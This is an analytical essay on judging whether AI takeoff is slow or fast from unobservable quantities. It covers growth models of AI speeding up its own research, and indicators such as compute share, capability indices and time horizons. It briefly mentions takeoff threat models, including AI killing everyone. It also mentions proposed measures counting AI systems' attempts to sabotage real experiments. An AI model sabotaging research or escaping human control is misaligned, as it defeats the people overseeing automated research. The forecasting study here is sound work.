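# Telling slow from fast AI takeoff in real time when key quantities are unobservable

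## What slow and fast takeoff mean and what cannot be observed

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from being roughly as useful as a human worker to being far more useful, with large effects on the world. Researchers disagree mainly about its speed. Loosely, a slow takeoff takes years and has large visible effects along the way, while a fast one takes months or less and comes with little warning. The difference matters most to people who have to choose precautions before they know which kind they are in.

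The right choice for a government deciding whether to require outside tests of new AI models, or a company deciding how heavily to guard its own, depends on the growth regime, meaning the rule that capability growth is following: steady, stepped up once to a new steady pace, or accelerating because AI speeds up AI research. If growth is steady, both can wait, learn from small accidents and add rules as the need becomes plain. If AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, waiting may use up most of the time available. But a government that prepares for a fast takeoff and gets a slow one will have delayed useful products and lost some of its credibility. Neither the government nor the company can observe the regime directly, so they have to infer it.

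Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains why takeoff speed matters. A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return, and less time for safety work on models that resemble the dangerous ones but cannot yet do great harm. It also gives the technology less time to spread, which makes it more likely that one developer ends up far ahead of everyone else. A slower takeoff gives weaker systems time to change the world first, so plans made today may not fit the world in which the strongest systems arrive.

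### Three definitions and one history

According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a post that collects competing definitions, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff speed by how long it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes, hours or days.

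Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that avoids having to say what "human-level" means. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. (If output never doubles within a year, the test gives no verdict.)

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his work, Davidson (2023) measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganising. He acknowledges that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Across 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, the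 median time was 2.9 years; a tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5.

These definitions can classify the same events differently, as with Davidson's own forecast. In his simulations, the median doubling time of world output is 21.1 years at ten years before full automation, 8.4 years at five years before, 2.4 at two and 0.7 at one. If we interpolate between those points, the first one-year doubling starts a little under two years before full automation, and output grows by roughly 75 to 85% over the four years before that doubling starts. This is just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast on Christiano's test, but a small change in the inputs would make it count as slow. Davidson also thinks output grows too quickly in these runs, because his model leaves out delays in putting AI to use.

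In the companion post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson accounts for those delays by separating capabilities takeoff (what AI could do) from impact takeoff (what it changes). He expects capabilities takeoff to last about three years. He expects impact takeoff to last about ten, provided the AI does what its developers intend, because firms and regulators take time to let it perform 20% and then more than 95% of economic tasks.

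| Yardstick | What it measures | Verdict on Davidson's central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Less than a year: "moderate" |
| Christiano | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes a one-year doubling | Narrowly "fast" |
| Davidson, capabilities | Time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100% | About 3 years |
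| Davidson, impact | Time from AI in use for 20% of economic tasks to more than 95% | About 10 years |

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a scaled version of Christiano's test to rough estimates of past world output. In those estimates, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, and every earlier doubling had taken more than 4,000 years. By the scaled test, this growth was faster than a slow takeoff, even though the doubling took 1,000 years.

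A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can still leave little time. In a case that only just passes his test, world output grows about 19% a year for four years and then 100% in the fifth. It quadruples in five years, after a long period of growth at about 3% a year. Ajeya Cotra reaches a similar conclusion in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*. She measures how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists. Even on the view she labels slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of that point.

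The word "slow" can also mislead about dates. In a slow takeoff, early AI systems already help with research, so progress runs ahead of the fast path, where little happens until a late jump. The blog Astral Codex Ten plots the two curves together, and the slow one is higher throughout. Davidson found the same trade-off in his model, where a takeoff two years shorter means full automation arrives three years later if the difficulty of building AI that can do everything stays fixed.

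### World output as a measure of takeoff

Christiano's test has the great advantage of using a number that statisticians already publish. Output also correlates with other things that governments care about, such as military power and technological progress. Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that if growth sped up sharply with no other good explanation, it would be reasonable to attribute most of the change to AI.

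Output may lag behind AI capabilities. Davidson concedes in the same document that dangerous capabilities could exist long before they have any economic effect, because regulation, caution and the work of reorganising firms delay that effect. Physical shortages add to the delay. A house needs materials and machines however much thinking goes into it, and in Davidson's growth model an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. Similarly, in Cotra's account of the fast view, AI improves itself to far beyond human ability within months while physical technology hardly changes.

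Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for a sudden takeoff, mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone. Steady GDP growth is therefore no reassurance to anyone who shares his view, and even those who reject it have to allow for the lag when reading GDP figures.

The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises a second objection: AI could improve gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to show up in output until near the end. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI can replace human labour completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI stood at about 1% of human output, so the total had risen from 1.01 to 2, which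 becomes a full doubling with a little ordinary growth. The takeoff is therefore just barely slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI is at an eighth of human output, and the total has grown by only about 12% in the previous four years. That takeoff is clearly fast, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases.

Christiano thought the real economy would be more complicated than this. Humans and AI make each other more productive, and shortages of computers and other capital limit growth, both of which make a slow takeoff more likely. But he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary between slow and fast. He also thought it fairly likely that takeoff would count as slow by some measures of output and fast by others.

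A simpler reason the test cannot guide a decision is that its result is certain only after output has doubled, over four years or over one. By then, most choices about precautions have already been made. Anyone who wants to know sooner has to look at AI capabilities and the research that produces them.

### What would settle the matter

Knowing four quantities would remove most of a decision-maker's uncertainty about the growth regime, but none of them is available, for reasons that vary by quantity.

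One quantity that cannot be observed is the true pace of capability growth. Benchmarks measure how particular systems do on particular tasks, but what matters for takeoff is what all AI systems together can do across all cognitive work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson knew of no straightforward way to measure that. His own measure, the percentage of tasks that AI could automate, is well defined in theory, but computing it would require a list of everything people do at work, the pay attached to each task, and a judgement about whether a year of effort would be enough to automate it. He warns that such measures risk being artefacts of a growth model, with no firm counterpart in the world.

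The share of AI research that AI does cannot be observed directly, because people and AI work on the same problems and each makes the other more useful. In Davidson's example, research output equals the number of humans multiplied by the number of AIs. Removing either would reduce output to zero, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit. He prefers to compare what humans achieve with AI to what the same humans would have achieved without it. If the first is twice the second, AI has doubled research output. But nobody can observe the second figure, because the researchers did have AI, so even a company with perfect records of its own laboratory would have to estimate it.

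Another key quantity is the return to further research, or how much progress another doubling of effort produces. It determines whether a speed-up from AI reinforces itself or fades as the remaining problems get harder. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research had produced about 1.25 doublings in the efficiency of AI algorithms, but he reported "massive uncertainty" in the underlying data. The figure assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, which is deliberately cautious, since most measurements in specific fields suggest one to two years. With a doubling time of one year and the same spending estimate, the figure would be about three doublings. Better records would narrow that range but would not show whether the next doubling will be harder to achieve than the last.

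The strength of unreleased models is different because their developers know it, at least in part. A company can test its newest model during training or while only staff are using it. Outsiders usually have to wait for access, and a company may hold a model back for months or never release it. Public scores therefore describe the frontier as it was at some unknown earlier time. If companies start holding models back for longer, public progress appears to slow even when internal progress has not. Staff at one company have the same difficulty judging its rivals' models.

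### Estimates that change after the fact

All four of these are, at least to an outsider, what statisticians call latent variables, which are quantities that matter but have to be inferred from other data. A real-time estimate uses only the data available at the time. The final estimate is a later estimate of the same past quantity, made with hindsight and corrected data. The revision is the final estimate minus the real-time estimate. A vintage is the state of the data, or of an estimate, on a given date.

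An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an analyst tracks AI capability on a points scale. At the end of year 1 she estimates that the frontier rose 10 points over the year. During year 2 a company releases a strong model that it had kept to itself throughout year 1, and other researchers find errors in one of the benchmarks. She redoes the calculation at the end of year 2 and gets these figures:

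| Vintage | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | 10 points | not yet available |
| End of year 2 | 15 points | 12 points |

For year 1, the real-time estimate was 10 and the final estimate is 15, a revision of +5. A minister who remembers last year's headline figure of 10 and now hears 12 for year 2 will conclude that progress has sped up by a fifth. But in the newer set of estimates, growth fell by a fifth, from 15 to 12. That comparison is also uncertain, because the 12 is itself a real-time estimate and next year's data may lift it above 15. The final estimate uses more data than the real-time one, but it may still be wrong.

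Central banks face the same kind of problem. They set interest rates partly by how far an economy is from the most it can produce without raising inflation, a limit nobody can observe. They have to estimate it from figures that statistical agencies may keep revising for years, and they must choose a rate before the revisions arrive.

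## Writing down what each growth path would show

Almost any capability chart will fit a story about acceleration if the analyst picks the story after seeing the chart. It is safer to write down beforehand what each growth regime would produce. Let A stand for AI capability, on a scale where progress so far has been roughly exponential, so that the natural logarithm of A has risen along a straight line. Four paths cover most of what people disagree about:

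- The trend stays steady, and log A keeps climbing at its old slope.
- Log A jumps once and then goes back to the old slope, as it might when a company releases a model it had been holding back.
- The slope steepens once and stays at its new value.
- The slope keeps steepening, because each gain in capability brings the next one sooner.

A jump may look the most dramatic on the day, although the pace of progress is the same before and after it.

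### Growth that feeds on itself

The simplest way to write the last path is to let the growth rate depend on the level already reached:

g = c·A^β

Here g is the proportional growth rate of A, and c is a constant. If β is zero, growth is exponential. If β is negative, growth slows as A rises. If β is positive, growth speeds up, and from a starting level A0 and a starting growth rate g0 the solution is

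A(t) = A0·(1 − β·g0·t)^(−1/β)

The bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(β·g0), where A becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects A to literally become infinite. The formula could still describe a long stretch of progress before it reaches some limit.

The value of β comes from a contest between two effects. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

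g = E^λ / A^d

E is effective research labour, λ measures how much progress rises with labour, and d measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A improves. (Chan and colleagues use the letter β for d.) If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives β = λ − d. Growth feeds on itself if the expanding workforce speeds up progress more than the rising difficulty slows it.

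Most authors report the ratio r = λ/d, which they call the returns to research. r is above 1 exactly when β is above 0. Davidson's figure of 1.25, based on past spending on software research, is an estimate of r.

AI does not yet do all the research. Suppose that making AI 1% more capable adds only s% to research effort, because people and scarce computers supply the rest. Then β = s·λ − d, which is positive only if s exceeds 1/r, or about 0.7 when r is 1.4. Below that level β is negative, and growth stays steady only as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips. So the straight line of the past few years does not imply that β has been zero.

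The same equation implies that a jump in A spread over a couple of years can look like a change of slope on a chart. Suppose λ and d both equal 1, growth is steady at 1 a year, and new tools permanently double research effort in a single step. Growth doubles immediately, but researchers then use up the easier ideas faster, and growth falls back to 1.23 times its old rate after a year and 1.07 times after two. A ends up twice as high as it would have been, growing at the old rate. For the slope to stay steeper, research effort has to keep growing faster than before.

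### How long the paths look alike

The self-feeding path is hard to spot early. On the steady path, log A rises by g0·t. Expanding the solution for small t shows that log A on the self-feeding path rises by the same amount plus about β·(g0·t)²/2, a gap that starts at zero and grows with the square of time.

Suppose g0 is 1 a year, which multiplies A by about 2.7 annually, and β is 0.3. The last column of the table below converts the gap into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. The conversion uses the estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) that the index rises about 6.5 points for each unit of log effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms).

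| Time elapsed | Rise in log A, steady path | Rise in log A, β = 0.3 | A relative to the steady path | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.54 | 1.04 times | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.19 | 1.2 times | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 2.00 | 3.05 | 2.9 times | 7 |
| 3 years | 3.00 | 7.68 | 107 times | 30 |

The curve goes to infinity at 3.3 years. After one year, with 30% of that time gone, the index is about one point above its old trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the first year of a runaway process would lift the index above trend by about as much as one minor model release. The growth rate is more revealing because it has risen by 43% by then, but an analyst has to estimate it from differences between noisy scores.

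The starting rate matters as much as β. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from a 1.5-fold gain per year, for small models, to a tenfold gain. At the tenfold rate, with the same β, the curve diverges after 17 months.

Whether growth counts as accelerating can also depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Analysts therefore need to choose a scale before they look for acceleration, because changing the scale can make it appear.

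Ord also shows that no finite run of measurements can establish that growth will reach infinity at a finite date. Suppose capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In many economic models, that would be the start of a climb to infinity. But if growth rates kept rising by ten points a month, A would follow e^(0.05t²), which is extremely fast but finite at every date. The outcome depends on how A behaves over its whole range, and stronger growth in one stretch can offset weak growth in another. A measured β above zero is some evidence for an explosion, but only over the range measured.

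### Reasons to expect the slope to keep rising

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, take their numbers from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and d = 1.01, so β is 0.39, and each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, matching the recent pace for training efficiency, progress becomes ten times faster than today about 17 months after AI takes over all the research.

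This calculation is fragile. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval for r includes values well below 1, where progress fades. The estimates count only published authors as researchers. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software probably came from more chips. But most such estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

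A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, since people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. Holding r at its average and capping λ at 1 lowers β to 0.28 and puts the tenfold speed-up at about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on whether r is above 1 than on the exact value of λ.

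A more detailed simulation, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), divides progress toward superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AI comes to do all of a company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given probability. In the second stage, AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

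Better coding matters less over time, because even a company with unlimited programmers has limited computers for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no new computers. This is the same condition as for positive β, with taste in place of headcount.

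Simulated outcomes range from superintelligence within months of full automation to a slowdown that only more computing power can reverse. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, the simulation gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

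The forecast dates are less stable than the reasoning behind them. The evaluation organisation METR built an alternative model with 8 parameters instead of the original's 33. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing a single parameter in the original can move the predicted arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, which early data barely constrain.

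The forecasters have also changed their views. In 2025, changes in modelling moved their central date for full coding automation three to five years later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, then moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months.

### What could hold the slope down

Both camps worry most about limits on computing power. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, large numbers of automated researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. In the notation above, s would fall as AI labour grew while the stock of computers stayed fixed, and β would turn negative.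 Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion in that case. They do not know whether experiments must grow this way, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

Some algorithms also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by a company's training compute. At that limit, if compute stops growing, capability does too, however much the algorithms improve.

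Tasks that AI cannot do set a different limit. If AI did nine-tenths of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly objects that models that count only the number of automated researchers imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. More copies of a system do not help with a task that no copy can do, so the paper separates the share of tasks AI can perform from the amount of work AI does per chip.

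Davidson and three co-authors answered part of this objection in a 2026 model that covers both software and hardware. They found that automation can produce an explosion despite such tasks if it spreads quickly enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

Uneven progress could produce a spurt that stalls. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Similarly, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

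Ord points out that AI improvements come in rounds, which the smooth equation leaves out. In each round, a system helps to design its successor, the company trains it, and the successor starts work. Training runs can take three months or more. If every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many fit before a given date, so A cannot reach infinity however much each one adds. Ord thinks a likely course is exponential growth at human speed, then a period when the rounds shorten and growth speeds up, then a much faster exponential, and finally a plateau. Someone measuring β during the speed-up would correctly find it positive, but could still be wrong to project it forward. Even if A stays finite, Ord notes, a single tenfold increase in pace would bring a decade of progress every year with no change in the shape of the curve.

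Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each unit of log efficiency is worth 6.5 ECI points, so for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that the company's models had made them four times as productive. There was little sign of any productivity gain in February 2025, and models have improved by 16 ECI points since then, so the reported gain works out to about 9% a point, less than the 15% needed. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that AI progress was not yet self-sustaining over that period, though the loop was strengthening.

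Their verdict depends heavily on r. With Ho and Whitfill's range for r of 1.2 to 1.9, the same formula gives a threshold that falls from 13% to 8% as r rises, so the 9% estimate would pass at the top of the range. This substitution is rough, since the two groups count research inputs differently. But if the true productivity gain was twofold, it comes to only about 4% a point, and the loop falls short of the threshold across the whole range.

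### What each side expects by 2028

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression, from AI that helps with programming to AI that carries out research on its own. Their predictions diverged after that point, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. The sample was drawn partly from people who had written papers on self-improving AI and partly from personal recommendations, and most of the 182 people invited did not take part, so the counts are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

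Forecasters in a pilot study that METR published in August 2025 thought a sharp acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave 8%.

Those who expect self-feeding growth point to how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before, and that if this trend continued, AI would complete months-long projects by mid-2028. On this view, the doubling time for software efficiency should shorten repeatedly over the next two years, even if companies hire and buy chips no faster than before, and each new model should add more to research productivity than the last.

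Sceptics can accept that AI systems are completing longer tasks and still expect progress to return towards the old trend once the easy optimisations run out. They expect large gains in code, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, and slower gains elsewhere. They also expect progress to slow if growth in computing power slows. A rising share of AI-written code does little to distinguish the two views, because both predict it.

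Some of the evidence may not be public. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models capable of AI research to internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

The table below compares the paths using the earlier example, in which log A had been rising by 1 a year. Each change is sized so that all four departures from the old trend equal 0.19 after one year. The departure that will end up highest is the lowest of the four at six months, and it moves clearly above the others only in the second year.

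| Hypothesis | Log A above the old trend at 6 months, 1 year and 2 years | Time per doubling of A | Other observations to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 0, 0, 0 | 8.3 months throughout | Progress slows if growth in researchers or compute slows |
| One-off jump | 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 | 8.3 months before and after the jump | One release or technique accounts for the gain |
| Temporary spurt (research effort rises once by 33%) | 0.12, 0.19, 0.25 | Shortens at once, then drifts back to 8.3 months | Gains cluster in work that is cheap to check, then level off |
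| Lasting change of slope (growth 19% faster) | 0.09, 0.19, 0.38 | 7.0 months throughout | Total research effort grows at a faster but constant rate |
| Slope that keeps rising (β = 0.3) | 0.04, 0.19, 1.05 | 7.5 months at first, then each doubling takes 81% as long as the last | The pace rises even with no faster growth in staff or compute, and each new model adds more to research than the last |

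## Choosing indicators: what each one measures, how late and how noisily

Analysts cannot observe log A directly, so they have to choose proxies and decide how far to trust each one. If AI started to speed up its own development, the signs would appear first in how companies do their research, then in the scores of their unreleased models, then in public benchmarks, then in sales and the price of computing time, and finally in national statistics. The early indicators give the most warning, but companies own the data and have reasons to keep it private.

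### Research inputs

Alphabet told investors in early 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google. Companies can report figures like this quickly, but the figures are easy to inflate because there is no agreed way to label code that people and AI wrote together. A share also cannot exceed 100%, so it flattens just when AI takes over the last few tasks, and those tasks may matter most.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 more informative measures. (This is a different paper from the study of intelligence explosions by Chan, Winter and colleagues.) Four of the measures, including the rate of defects in AI-generated work and the number of times AI systems try to sabotage real experiments, concern whether people can keep control of automated research. The other ten concern how much of the research AI does or how fast AI advances.

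| Measure | What would point to automation | Collected when the paper came out? | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share: compute as a percentage of all AI R&D spending | A rise, as computers replace paid researchers | Companies have the accounts but had yet to report the share | Chip prices, larger training runs, waste |
| Distribution of compute | More compute for a company's own AI agents, relative to what serves customers | Companies track compute closely; outsiders have rough estimates from spending | Efficiency gains, customer demand |
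| Researchers' time allocation | Less time coding and running experiments, more time directing AI and checking its work | No; someone has to write the tracking software | New company priorities |
| Headcount and spread of performance | Fewer researchers, or a wider gap between the best and the rest | In personnel records, and partly on LinkedIn | Funding, the job market |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Managers adopt AI recommendations with little change | No | Staff may understate AI's role |
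| Permission lists | AI may take more actions without human approval | Companies set permissions but had yet to compile them systematically | Exceptions, careless approvals |
| Staff reports of productivity | Larger reported gains | Occasionally | Novelty, rising expectations |
| Tests on AI R&D tasks | Higher scores | Yes, routinely | Leaked questions, different test set-ups |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone beats the mixed team | A few | The skill of the people who take part |
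| Compute needed for a fixed score | A faster fall | Partly, from published results | Larger training runs, better data |

The capital share is among the simplest indicators to collect, since it needs only a division, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a company spends $100 million on researchers and $400 million on compute, a capital share of 80%. If the price of compute rises by 30% and nothing else changes, the share rises to 84%, although AI is doing no more of the work. The share also becomes less sensitive as it grows. At 95%, doubling the amount of compute per researcher raises it only to 97.4%. The ratio of compute spending to labour spending avoids that problem, because it would double from 19 to 38.

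Headcount is also ambiguous because AI can make each researcher more valuable until automation is complete, so a company with very effective AI tools might hire more people.

Chan and colleagues warn that even good data on automation could mislead. AI might do almost all the tasks in a laboratory but still need people to set the research direction. Most of these measures would then be high even though progress was no faster than before. If AI later learned to set the direction too, progress could speed up enormously while the measures barely changed.

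They also call many of their measures lagging indicators, because the measures record automation that has already happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the degree to which AI accelerates AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains. Both descriptions can be right, because changes in how a laboratory works come after the AI that made them possible but before the better models that result.

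Companies would supply most of this information themselves, and they might overstate their figures to attract investors or understate them to discourage regulators. Chan and colleagues suggest outside checks and confidential reports to governments, which could combine data from the whole industry.

### Results from unreleased models

Public data leave out models that companies have not released. METR, for instance, publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public.

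This blind spot can make steady progress look uneven. Suppose a company's internal progress is steady, but over a year the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five. The year's public releases then cover only nine months of internal progress, which looks like a 25% slowdown. If the delay shrinks back to two months over the following year, that year's releases cover 15 months of progress, which looks like a 25% speed-up. An analyst who knew when each model finished training could correct for this.

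Direct access to a developer's internal data removes the delay but leaves much of the ambiguity. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. Even so, Sarma and colleagues judge that outsiders' inferences about automation from indirect signals would be far less reliable than the laboratories' own monitoring.

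### How a capability index is built

Anthropic condenses its test results into an index of its own, the AECI, modelled on the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rest on item response theory, a method for comparing students who have sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group behind the ECI uses this formula for an index of mathematical ability:

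P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises with ability. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, so each benchmark gets its own a and b. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that together best match the observed scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

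The formula has no natural units. Adding 10 to every θ and every b changes none of the predictions, so the index needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Benchmarks become uninformative when models get nearly everything right. Take a benchmark of 200 questions, all with the same difficulty and a = 1:

| Ability above difficulty (θ − b) | Expected score | Gain in score from one more unit of ability | Standard error of θ |
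|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 23 points | 0.14 |
| 2 | 88% | 7 points | 0.22 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.1 points | 0.53 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.4 points | 0.87 |

When θ is five units above the benchmark's difficulty, the uncertainty about θ is six times what it is when the two are equal. If a model gets every question right, the best-fitting θ is infinite. Penalising extreme values keeps the estimate finite, but the score then depends partly on the size of the penalty.

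Faulty questions cause the opposite error. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, so the formula puts its ability only about 3.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and further progress doesn't show up in the score. For another of its indices, Epoch AI corrects for this by rescaling each score between the rate expected from guessing and the highest achievable score, which must be known for the correction to work. With a guessing rate of 25% and a highest achievable score of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

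Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests. An index such as the ECI has to add harder benchmarks to remain useful. Because all the scores are estimated together, each addition can change the scores of old models as well as new ones, so the ECI has vintages, as GDP data do.

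The choice of benchmarks also determines what θ means. Using a single number treats ability as one-dimensional, but models are better at some things than others. If Epoch AI added many coding tests, θ would rise for models that are good at coding, even if no model had changed.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compared the two indices in spring 2026, when the ECI combined 37 benchmarks. His best guess was that Anthropic's index contained more coding and agentic tasks (ones where the model acts on its own over many steps), while mathematics had more influence on the ECI. He had also heard that Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original, which made the later scores on Anthropic's index slightly too high. Suppose the newer version would have scored 133 on Epoch AI's scale, and GPT-5 stayed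 at 150. Calling the newer version 130 stretches the gap between them from 17 points to 20, so a model that should score 160 gets nearly 162.

On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates converted from Anthropic's own scores put it on the existing ECI trend. The results differ because Anthropic's chart compared Mythos with earlier Anthropic models, while the outside chart compared it with models from all the leading companies. Anthropic had previously lagged on the ECI, so part of its apparent acceleration may have been catching up.

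New ECI scores usually appear within days or weeks of a release. Companies can raise them by training towards the benchmarks or publishing only good results, and test questions leaking into training data can also raise them. The latest high is 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (Epoch AI, "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026"). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tried on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the group's standard for an employee.

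### The time horizon and its error bars

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at METR, introduced the time horizon to express AI capability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent on the task six times. For each model, it fits a curve to the results across all tasks, which can be written as

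P(success) = σ(k(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k is the steepness of the curve, and the horizon h is the value of t at which the model succeeds half the time. The formula has the same form as the one for the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of a fitted difficulty. The horizon measures difficulty in human time, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for 12 hours.

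The curve is shallow, so h is very sensitive to results on long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, while Todd puts its horizon for 80% success at about one hour. By these figures, the model could do half of the 12-hour tasks but still failed a fifth of the one-hour tasks, which implies that k is about 0.56. At that steepness, raising the success rate on tasks near the horizon by five percentage points lengthens the horizon by more than 40%. METR's suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more at the time, so one or two extra successes among them could make that difference.

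Once a model can do most of the long tasks, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls below half, so the estimate of that length depends on extending the curve beyond the data. The human times are also least certain for the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

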